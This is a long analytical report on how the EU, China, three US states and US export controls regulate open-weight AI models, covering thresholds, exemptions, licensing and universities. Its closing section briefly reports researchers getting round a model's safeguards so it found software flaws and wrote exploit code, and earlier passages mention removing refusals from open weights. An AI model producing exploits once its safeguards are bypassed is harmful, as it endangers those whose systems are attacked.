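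Other researchers think the exemption is too generous. In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse assessed more than 45 AI systems whose makers called them open, and found that many were open-weight at best. They warn that a legal test based on a single feature, such as the licence, rewards "open-washing", in which a company claims the benefits of openness without accepting the scrutiny.

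The Commission has since narrowed the exemption by excluding models that have restrictive licences or cost money, and every developer must still provide a summary of its training data. But the critics are right that the exemption waives some information that open release doesn't replace. The technical file covers how a developer trained and tested its model and how much computation it used, and publishing the weights reveals little of that.

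The missing compute figure matters most because it largely determines whether the exemption applies. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP owes two documents, while one that reports 1.1 × 10^25 must evaluate its model for systemic risks and report accidents. The AI Office can demand the figure, but only if it suspects something is wrong. According to Uuk's newsletter, The Future Society and two other advocacy groups sent EU leaders an open letter asking for the capacity to verify what developers report, including their compute. For open-weight models, a cheaper first step would be to require developers to publish their compute estimate as a condition of the exemption. Modifiers could then calculate their own threshold.

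## China's registration of public AI services

China regulates AI mainly when someone offers it to the Chinese public as a service, and publishing a model's weights does not by itself count as offering a service. The government can therefore vet the country's chatbots before they launch while Chinese companies publish the world's strongest open-weight models. Since October 2026, separate technology export rules have also applied to the publication of some very large models, but so far they only require developers to register.

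### What a public service has to file

China's rules for public generative AI services are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which several government bodies issued in July 2023. In AGORA's translation, Article 2 covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 22 includes companies that provide such a service through a programming interface.

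An April 2023 draft would have required every provider to apply to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, for a security assessment before launch. Article 17 of the final version requires an assessment only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). Those services must also file details of their algorithms. A general chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people almost certainly falls into this category.

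For these services, the filing works like a licence. The search company Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to reporters in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after the regulator approved it.

A national standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025, describes what the assessment should cover. CSET published a translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The law firm CMS, in *AI laws and regulation in China*, says the standard covers training data, the model and the provider's security measures. The standard is formally voluntary, but a provider that ignored it would have trouble passing the assessment.

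China's security standard for generative AI services lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, stolen trade secrets and unreliable medical advice. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse, of which it must refuse at least 95 percent, and 500 that it should answer, of which it may refuse no more than 5 percent. The second limit prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing to discuss politics at all.

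These tests suit a government worried about what a chatbot tells its citizens. They are much less informative about published weights, because users can remove a model's refusals, and because a model that answers political questions acceptably may still be good at breaking into networks.

### Universities without a public service

Article 2 of the Interim Measures also exempts companies, industry associations, educational and research institutions, public cultural bodies and similar organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering a service to the mainland public. A Chinese university can therefore train a model of any size, study it and let its own researchers use it without filing anything under these rules.

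A university that uploads its model's weights probably stays within China's research exclusion, because people who download the weights have to generate the content themselves. A free public demonstration on the university's website is more likely to require the filing, since it is a service even if nobody pays for it. In the EU, uploading the weights already makes the research exclusion doubtful.

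### Permits in the scholars' drafts

China has no general AI law. Members of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, proposed one in June 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Two groups of scholars had already written full drafts. Neither draft has legal effect, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institute, published a draft model AI law in August 2023. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is an English translation. The draft's main instrument is a "negative list" of AI activities. Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI explains in DigiChina's *Forum: Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* that developers and providers would need a government permit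 before developing or releasing anything on the list. Activities outside the list would need only a filing.

This is licensing in the strict sense, and it would apply at a much earlier stage than the Interim Measures do. A university that wanted to develop something on the list would need a permit for the research itself, even if it never planned to offer the result to anyone. The effect on academics would depend on the list, which a new national regulator would write and update. A list confined to a few dangerous capabilities would leave nearly all academic work unaffected, while one that named large language models in general would require permits for much more of it.

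The scholars were friendlier to open-source developers on liability. Version 2.0 of their model law, from April 2024, added detail on open-source AI, as Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reported. Someone who gave away part of the code needed for AI development, and clearly explained its function and risks, would not be liable for the consequences. Someone who gave away a complete AI system could have their liability reduced or removed only if they proved that they had a compliance system that met national standards and had taken suitable safety measures.

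A large company could prove that more easily than a volunteer project could. The relief would also not help a developer who had been refused a permit. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* keeps the negative list and adds a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025), which apparently describes the same update, says the update would also clarify when developers may train open-source models on copyrighted work.

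The rival draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, comes from a group that includes the law professors Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun. It relies more on liability, setting out when developers, providers and users would each be responsible for misuse. It would also allow training on copyrighted material in most cases. Legal 500 describes its approach as risk-based, with stronger oversight of advanced systems, and mentions a licensing mechanism only in the CASS draft.

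An open-weight developer would probably prefer Zhang and Yang's approach before release, because the developer would not have to wait for a permit. After a disaster, it might prefer the CASS draft, which gives it a defined way to reduce its liability.

### Reported talks about closing the top models

In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models (carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). Two of the three unnamed sources said the talks covered both open and closed models. Two said officials were still discussing the scope and might restrict only future models. No text of the proposed restrictions is public.

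The same report describes a roundtable of Chinese legal experts in May, which an official journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised. The participants proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced technology. Under their proposal, developers of the most sensitive frontier models could not publish them, or could release them only within China. That would be the closest Chinese equivalent to a ban on open weights, but it is a proposal by scholars.

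Ten days after the Reuters story, China's leader, Xi Jinping, told an AI conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as a promise to keep publishing. Webster (2026) disagrees in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* because Xi also called in the speech for AI to remain secure and controllable. He thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two aims.

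Webster thinks Beijing tolerates open models partly because they bring Chinese companies customers, investment and talent, and undercut expensive American services. They also suit companies that lack the chips to serve every user themselves. He doubts that fear of dissidents will end this tolerance, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible reason for a crackdown.

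### Export registration since October 2026

The government's next official step fits Webster's guess fairly well. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export-control catalogue. Their examples include prohibiting exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and restricting exports of AI that helps find software flaws.

These additions were a draft, open for comment until 15 November. But the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), also created a duty that applied at once. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the export with MOFCOM. This includes transferring ownership abroad and licensing Chinese technology for use abroad. On the form, exporters must identify themselves and the recipient, and state the technology's destination,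 purpose and value. The announcement mentions no approval requirement, so for now exporters must register but do not need a licence under this duty.

The catalogue bans the export of prohibited technologies and requires a licence to export restricted ones, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, which translates an earlier ministry interview. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that the draft would restrict models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the 3-trillion class, exceeds that threshold.

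A parameter threshold covers different models from a compute threshold. Training a model with 2 trillion parameters, only 50 billion of which are used for each token, on 20 trillion tokens requires about 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This model would reach China's parameter threshold but stay below the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A smaller model trained for much longer could be more capable and still fall below China's threshold.

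In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a published interview, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that under the draft, open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for "automatic" licences, which would let exports go ahead almost as soon as the developer reported them. The ministries would not control technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers.

A company would generally need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on a foreign bank's own computers, but it could get an automatic licence to publish the same model openly, and the bank could then download the weights. Selling access through a programming interface would need no export licence, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reported. The controls would therefore restrict closed models more than open ones. This is odd if the government's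 main worry is dangerous capabilities, but it makes sense if the government also wants to protect commercial secrets and keep foreign developers using Chinese technology.

A developer would still need the automatic licence before publishing, and officials could slow the process or remove open releases from the list of automatic cases. In the Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is showing it can shut off the flow of models without doing so now. Webster had written in August that the government could already stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". The new catalogue would give it a routine procedure for doing so.

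The ban on exporting malicious-code technology could matter more than the parameter threshold. The draft's automatic licences cover restricted technologies, so they would not help a developer whose model fell under a prohibition. A general-purpose model that writes good code can also write malicious code, as GLM-5.3 did against Firefox. Officials could treat such a model as ordinary software or as a prohibited technology, depending on how they apply the final technical definitions. During the interim period, exporters decide for themselves whether they need to register.

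The rules have not visibly slowed open releases. Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) cites a social media account linked to state television, which said that by 22 October, six days after the announcement, DeepSeek and the Shanghai company MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the same account as saying that AI companies could carry on commercialising their models as usual.

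Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026) reports that MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange it had completed technology export registration with the Commerce Ministry for some recently released models and some it expected to release. So a company can register a model before releasing it, and the process doesn't seem to involve testing the finished weights. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the rules took effect.

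Universities have no general exemption from export registration. A Chinese laboratory that licensed a listed technology to a foreign partner would have to register, whether or not it offered a public service. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports that joint research using foreign resources would qualify for automatic licences once the catalogue takes effect. That would reduce the delay, but the university would still have to recognise that its work was on the list.

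### One release under both sets of rules

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 3 trillion parameters, opens a chatbot based on it and publishes the weights. Assuming that Caixin's threshold also decides which models need registering now, the duties are:

| Act | Interim Measures | Export rules |
|---|---|---|
| The developer opens the chatbot to the Chinese public | Security assessment and algorithm filing | None |
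| The developer publishes the weights worldwide | None | Registration now; an automatic licence under the draft catalogue |
| A Chinese company hosts the model for the Chinese public | Its own filing, or a simpler registration | None |
| A Chinese university runs the model internally | None | None |
| A foreign user downloads, alters or hosts the model abroad | None | None |

The hosting company can normally use a simpler registration with the provincial internet regulator if its app only calls a model that another company has already filed. If it downloads the weights, fine-tunes them and runs its own service, it will probably need a full filing, because the regulator has not assessed the altered model.

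A foreign user of a Chinese open-weight model has no obligations to the Chinese government unless they offer a service to the public in mainland China. If they do and the service breaks Chinese rules, Article 20 of the Interim Measures lets the authorities have it blocked. Either way, the user may have duties under the developer's terms and their own country's laws.

If this were the model in the hospital example, the Chinese rules would cover neither the stranger who removed its refusals nor the foreign company that hosted his copy. The developer would have registered the export, but neither that registration nor the chatbot's assessment would have required it to test what the model could do after someone else fine-tuned it.

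## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois base a developer's duties first on how much computation went into its model and then on the developer's revenue, whereas China bases them mainly on what the developer does with the model, such as opening a chatbot to the public or exporting the weights. California enacted S.B. 53 in September 2025. New York settled the final text of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and Illinois enacted S.B. 315 in July. All three laws require developers to publish documents and report accidents, but none requires a licence or official approval for a model.

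### The argument for regulating companies

Two months before California acted, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that a frontier AI law should not depend on a model threshold. They suggested that it instead cover developers whose spending on broadly capable AI reaches $1 billion a year. They objected that training compute is hard to count and a poor proxy for danger. They also considered applying a law directly to models with dangerous abilities. Researchers disagree about how to measure such abilities, which are hardest to assess during training, when they are likely to emerge. Such a law would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law.

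They add that risk can come from a combination of models. A company might run hundreds of small models together on one task. It might also connect a capable agent that lacks bioweapons knowledge to a weaker model that has it, and neither model would have to reach a compute threshold. A model-based law must also define when a modified model counts as new. Under an entity-based law, a company could instead report regularly on what its systems can do and how it has tested them.

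That last advantage mostly disappears when a company publishes weights, because its reports can't cover what strangers build from them.

One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already see through such arrangements, for example with the common-control tests used in banking. They add that an attempt would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

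They have more trouble with the objection that models well behind the frontier may become dangerous too. They say the leading companies would still need their own rules, but concede that for everyone else they "do not have any very good answer". They think restricting who may use or possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure. The lack of a good answer for other developers leaves a large gap for open weights, since an open model that trails the frontier by a few months may come from a developer that spends far less than $1 billion.

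The expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing S.B. 1047 preferred thresholds based on a model's properties. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group warned that thresholds based on a developer's properties, such as headcount, "may inadvertently ignore key players", and thought training compute might be the most attractive option.

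California used both tests, a combination that Ball and Ramakrishnan had called a sensible intermediate step. But the legislature measured size by revenue, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested AI spending. As a result, a start-up that spends $3 billion on training before it earns anything counts as small, while a university with a large hospital counts as big even if it spends almost nothing on AI.

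### California's two levels

Under S.B. 53, a general-purpose model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations. Whoever trained it is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) assigns these main duties:

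| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Normally every three months |

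The basic facts include the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Most laboratories already put nearly all of this in the model card that accompanies a release, and the law allows disclosure in a model card.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their own approach to testing and risk and then follow it, but doesn't specify which tests to run or what level of risk is too high. Lawmakers weakened the bill considerably before passing it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

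The lower level has no minimum revenue, so a nonprofit laboratory with no income would be a frontier developer if it trained a large enough model. It would face little risk of a fine, though, because in all three states the civil penalties for breaking the reporting rules apply only to large developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts the lack of a revenue minimum with a congressional draft that would have set a $50 million floor and overridden state laws on model development for three years.

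Few models are known to be over the threshold. The three that CSIS counted were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might become dangerous and need another law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, considering advice from academics and the open-source community. The legislature decides whether to make any changes. A plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster that S.B. 1047 would have started, is due on the same date if the legislature has funded the work.

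### Whether a university is a "person"

S.B. 53 has no exemption for universities. It applies to any "person" who trains a frontier model, but doesn't define "person". A private university such as Stanford almost certainly counts, since the legal term ordinarily includes private organisations as well as individuals.

It is harder to tell whether S.B. 53 covers the University of California, and the text alone doesn't settle the question. S.B. 1047's definition of "person" arguably excluded public universities, but S.B. 53 drops that definition, so the university loses its best argument for exemption. The university's legal status as a corporation governed by its regents also favours coverage. However, courts sometimes presume that general words such as "person" exclude public bodies unless the legislature clearly includes them. S.B. 53 also names the university as the preferred home for CalCompute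 but never gives it a developer's duties.

If a university is covered, its revenue probably makes it a large developer. The law doesn't define "annual gross revenues" or exclude tuition, research grants, donations or hospital fees. A court might decide that donations aren't revenue, but a major research university would usually exceed $500 million without them. A laboratory controlled by a university would have to add the university's revenue to its own, because the law counts affiliates' revenue.

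A private university that trained a frontier model would have the same duties as OpenAI, while a start-up with $400 million in sales would only have to publish basic facts and report incidents. Legislators chose the revenue test to spare small companies and apparently gave little thought to universities. The problem is hypothetical for now, because no university has nearly enough computing power to train such a model. It would become real sooner if fine-tuning someone else's model were enough to trigger these duties.

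### Whether a fine-tuner inherits the original compute

Under S.B. 53, the operations used to train a model include those from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a laboratory publishes a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and a graduate student fine-tunes it with another 4 × 10^19, for about $82. The total for the student's version exceeds 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model. Fine-tuning is a form of training, so by this reasoning the student has trained a frontier model and is a frontier developer.

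The definition of a frontier developer, however, suggests that the original training run does not count as the student's own. It covers someone who has trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The student used less than a millionth of that amount. If the original run counted as the student's, that phrase would be redundant, because every frontier model has passed the threshold by definition. The legislature also wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. If the student's work belonged to a wealthy private university, counting the original run would require the university to publish a full safety framework because of an $82 experiment.

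The best argument for the broad reading is that the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the rule that counts compute from the original training run. The narrow reading would also leave some frontier models without a frontier developer. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, which costs about $157 million at $2.82 per H100-hour, and another company trains it further with 3 × 10^25, for about $59 million. The result is a frontier model at 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but neither company used 10^26 itself.

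Lawyers have not settled on an answer. Glassman, in *California's SB 53*, describes the law as aimed at any company with more than $500 million in revenue that "trains, fine-tunes, or deploys a frontier model". That description is wrong to include deployment, since a company that only hosts a model has not trained one, and it is probably wrong to include ordinary fine-tuning. The narrow reading fits the law's wording better, and a court would probably adopt it for the student but might hesitate to do so for the company that spent $59 million.

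New York copied California's definition almost word for word, so the same analysis applies there. Illinois shortened the definition to cover a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", without specifying who must have used that power. The student can still argue that these words would be redundant unless they referred to the student's own training, but the argument is weaker. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois’s New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says the law isn't aimed at tools that most businesses customise in-house. That fairly describes the law's purpose, but the definition has no exception for those tools.

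The question matters only to people who haven't trained a frontier model. A company that has is already a frontier developer and would have to publish a report if it released a substantially modified version of someone else's frontier model.

### New York's exemption and the lost transfer rule

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces the original text with one very close to S.B. 53.

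The original RAISE Act measured a developer's size by its computing costs. According to the National Law Review, Hochul got legislators to use California's revenue test instead. The original act could also have covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output, if they cost at least $5 million to train. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final version leaves them out. This helps small laboratories that publish weights, because distillation is one of the cheaper ways to make a strong model.

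The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are "engaging in academic research regarding artificial intelligence models". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists this exemption as a difference from S.B. 53.

The phrase "to the extent" ties the exemption to an activity. Columbia University could train a frontier model and study it without any duties under the act, but if it sold hospitals access to the model, those sales would probably not be exempt. The act doesn't mention publishing weights. Researchers routinely publish their materials, so releasing weights with a scientific paper should qualify, though a release designed to win commercial users might not. A chemistry department that trained a general-purpose model to study chemistry could also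 have trouble qualifying, because the exemption uses the words "regarding artificial intelligence models."

The exemption also covers only universities in New York. The act applies to models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, which plausibly includes a model that New Yorkers can download. If Stanford published a frontier model, it might have duties in New York that Columbia would not. Independent nonprofit laboratories are not exempt, even in New York. Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York universities and research institutions, is exempt whether or not it is doing research.

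The original act had a rule, since removed, on transferring a model. A developer could pass its legal duties to a recipient by transferring all of its intellectual property in the model, including the right to resell it. An ordinary open-weight release would not have met that test, because the developer keeps its rights and only gives others permission to use the model. The rule would have mattered more for a university that sold its model outright to a company.

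The final act mentions a change of ownership only as a reason for a large developer to update its paperwork. If Columbia sold a frontier model today, the university would have been exempt when it trained the model, and a buyer that had never trained one would not be a frontier developer. The act might impose no duties on anyone for the model until the buyer trained it further, and even then the buyer could rely on the narrow reading of the definition. A buyer that was already a large frontier developer would find it much harder to argue that the purchased model was not one of its own.

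### Illinois and its audits

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed S.B. 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5, and the House passed the Senate's text unchanged, 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't need a safety framework until 2028.

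The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has no university exemption or transfer rule. It defines "person" with a list that ends in nongovernmental organisations. The University of Illinois, which is public, can therefore argue that it is outside the law, but private universities such as the University of Chicago and Northwestern cannot. New York uses the same definition, so its university exemption matters most to private universities.

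From 2028, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer and must see the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

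The auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework and met its other publication duties. It doesn't certify models before release, as auditors would have done under one draft of S.B. 1047, so it can't delay a release. An annual audit can still lead a company to fix a model that runs on its own servers, but if the audit finds that the company skipped a test before publishing weights, the company can correct this only in its next release.

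New York and Illinois also come closer to a licence than California does, though their laws require only registration. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement giving their name, addresses, main owners and contacts. They must also pay a share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for failing to file is up to $1,000 a day. Neither law requires the agency to approve the statement or lets it turn a developer away because a model is dangerous.

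### Publishing weights as deployment

Under all three laws, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets outsiders use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. Publishing weights plainly qualifies, so an open-weight developer must publish its report no later than the weights, just as a company launching a chatbot must publish one by launch.

In California and New York, giving someone access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it. Illinois's exception also includes "researching" the model. A laboratory that shares weights only with approved scientists would therefore have a good case in Illinois that it hasn't deployed the model. Its case would be less certain in the other two states if the scientists wanted to study something other than the model's performance or safety. A public download would be hard to fit into any of these exceptions,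 because anyone can use it for any purpose.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| University exemption | None | Academic AI research at colleges in the state | None |
| Access that is not deployment | Developing or evaluating the model | Same as California | Also researching it |
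| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Filing by large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The laws make some allowance for open releases. Developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they protect "unreleased" weights from theft, so this duty ends when the weights are published. None of the laws requires developers to be able to shut a model down. New York also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else, such as a stranger who removed the safeguards, caused the harm.

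The laws are less clear about whether a developer must test for how others might modify its model. A large developer must assess foreseeable catastrophic risks from deploying its model, and deployment includes making it available for modification. This suggests that the developer should test what happens when someone fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals. But the laws leave the choice of tests to the developer, whereas S.B. 1047 would have explicitly required this one.

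The laws also cover hacking less fully than weapons. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model need only give a person expert-level help. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the hospital example, a customer directs the attack, so it would probably fall outside the definition even if it disabled every hospital in the state. The laboratory would probably have nothing to report, unless the attack injured someone and the stranger had altered the weights without permission. The evidence that open weights add to risk is strongest in cybersecurity, and human attackers are the obvious people to use those weights.

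Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that duties should follow what a developer knows and controls. His example is a California law that makes operating systems collect users' ages, which legislators revised to exempt anyone who distributes software on terms that let others copy, change and share it. S.B. 53 has no comparable exemption, but most of its duties pass Slater's test, because a developer can write a framework and a report before it gives up control. Incident reporting fits the test less well, because California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, and a developer that can't see what people do with its model may never discover one.

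The hosting company is better placed to notice, but none of the three states requires it to report unless it has trained a frontier model itself. New York and Illinois set penalties for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure. However, neither law defines "large frontier model", and only large frontier developers have to file.

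## US export licences for chips and model weights

California, New York and Illinois let developers release a model without asking permission, but federal export law requires exporters to get a licence before they send certain goods, software and technical information abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this system under the Export Administration Regulations. BIS has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022. In January 2025 it added a control on the weights of some closed models, but never enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers against two Anthropic models. Open-weight models have largely fallen outside these rules because the regulations don't cover published information.

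### Published information and foreign staff

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export". The export is to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If the regulations controlled a university's model weights, letting a Chinese doctoral student in California copy them could count as an export to China.

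Two exclusions prevent this in most academic laboratories. One covers published information and software, which Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research* describes as material available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Weights that anyone may download and share appear to meet this test, however capable the model is. A ban on military use probably makes no difference, because it limits how people use the model but still lets them share it. But a laboratory that takes the more cautious approach of giving weights only to approved scientists, and forbids them to share the files, probably hasn't published them and so gets less protection.

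The other exclusion covers technology and software that results from fundamental research and "is intended to be published", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Journal acceptance doesn't matter, according to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. A university that plans to post a model's weights can therefore let foreign students train the model beforehand. The Bureau confirms in separate guidance that the university can also work with an institution on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that face special licence requirements, if the collaboration stays within fundamental research.

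The research exclusion doesn't cover controlled technology that someone else supplies for the research. If a company lent a university controlled weights that it did not plan to publish, giving a foreign student a copy could require a licence. A project also becomes subject to export controls if its lead researcher accepts limits on publication or on foreign staff. Companies sometimes ask for such limits in return for funding or access. Neither exclusion covers chips, because they are goods.

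| What a laboratory does | Likely position under the exclusions |
|---|---|
| Posts weights that anyone may download and share | Excluded as published |
| Lets a foreign student train a model it intends to publish | Excluded as fundamental research |
| Shares weights with a few scientists who may not pass them on | Not published; needs a licence if the weights are controlled |
| Lets a foreign student copy a company's closed weights | Not covered; needs a licence if the weights are controlled |
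| Sends advanced chips to a partner abroad | Not covered; may need a licence |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The outgoing Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025. It extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world and capped how many some countries could buy. The chip controls were compute-based licensing on a larger scale than any other government had attempted. The rule also had a model-based trigger, requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

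The control on weights applied only to closed models. A laboratory might have needed a licence to copy its weights to a data centre abroad, but could have posted the same weights online without one. China's draft export catalogue has a similar imbalance.

The rule also linked the threshold for closed models to the progress of open ones. As ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, it exempted any model trained with less computation than the most advanced published model. In effect:

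closed-weight threshold = 10^26 FLOP, or the training compute of the most advanced open-weight model, whichever is larger

When the rule came out, the largest known open models had used less than 10^26 operations, so the fixed figure applied. If a company had later published the most advanced open model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a competitor's closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have needed no export licence.

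The formula resembles NTIA's comparison with models that people can already download, but it uses computation instead of ability. An efficiently trained open model could therefore match the best closed ones without raising the threshold, and an inefficient one could raise it too far. Foreign developers could also have loosened an American control by publishing large models.

Companies would have had trouble applying the formula, because many developers don't disclose their training compute. They could classify their own models using official guidance and technical opinions, or ask BIS to do it. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), cloud providers in some cases had to ask whether a customer planned to export the model it was training on their machines, because the providers could be liable for helping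 with an unlicensed export.

The control on weights was unlikely to affect American universities, since 10^26 operations cost nearly $200 million and academics usually publish their models anyway. The worldwide chip licences mattered more to universities abroad. The Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* notes, however, that BIS added licence exceptions to make some exports easier.

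Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, because it had "stifled American innovation". Industry and allied governments had also protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

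### The June 2026 order against Mythos and Fable

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without writing a general rule. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic such a letter. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos or Fable models to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). It covered Anthropic's foreign employees too. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

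The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got round the safeguards on Fable 5, the version for the general public. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the model then identified software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

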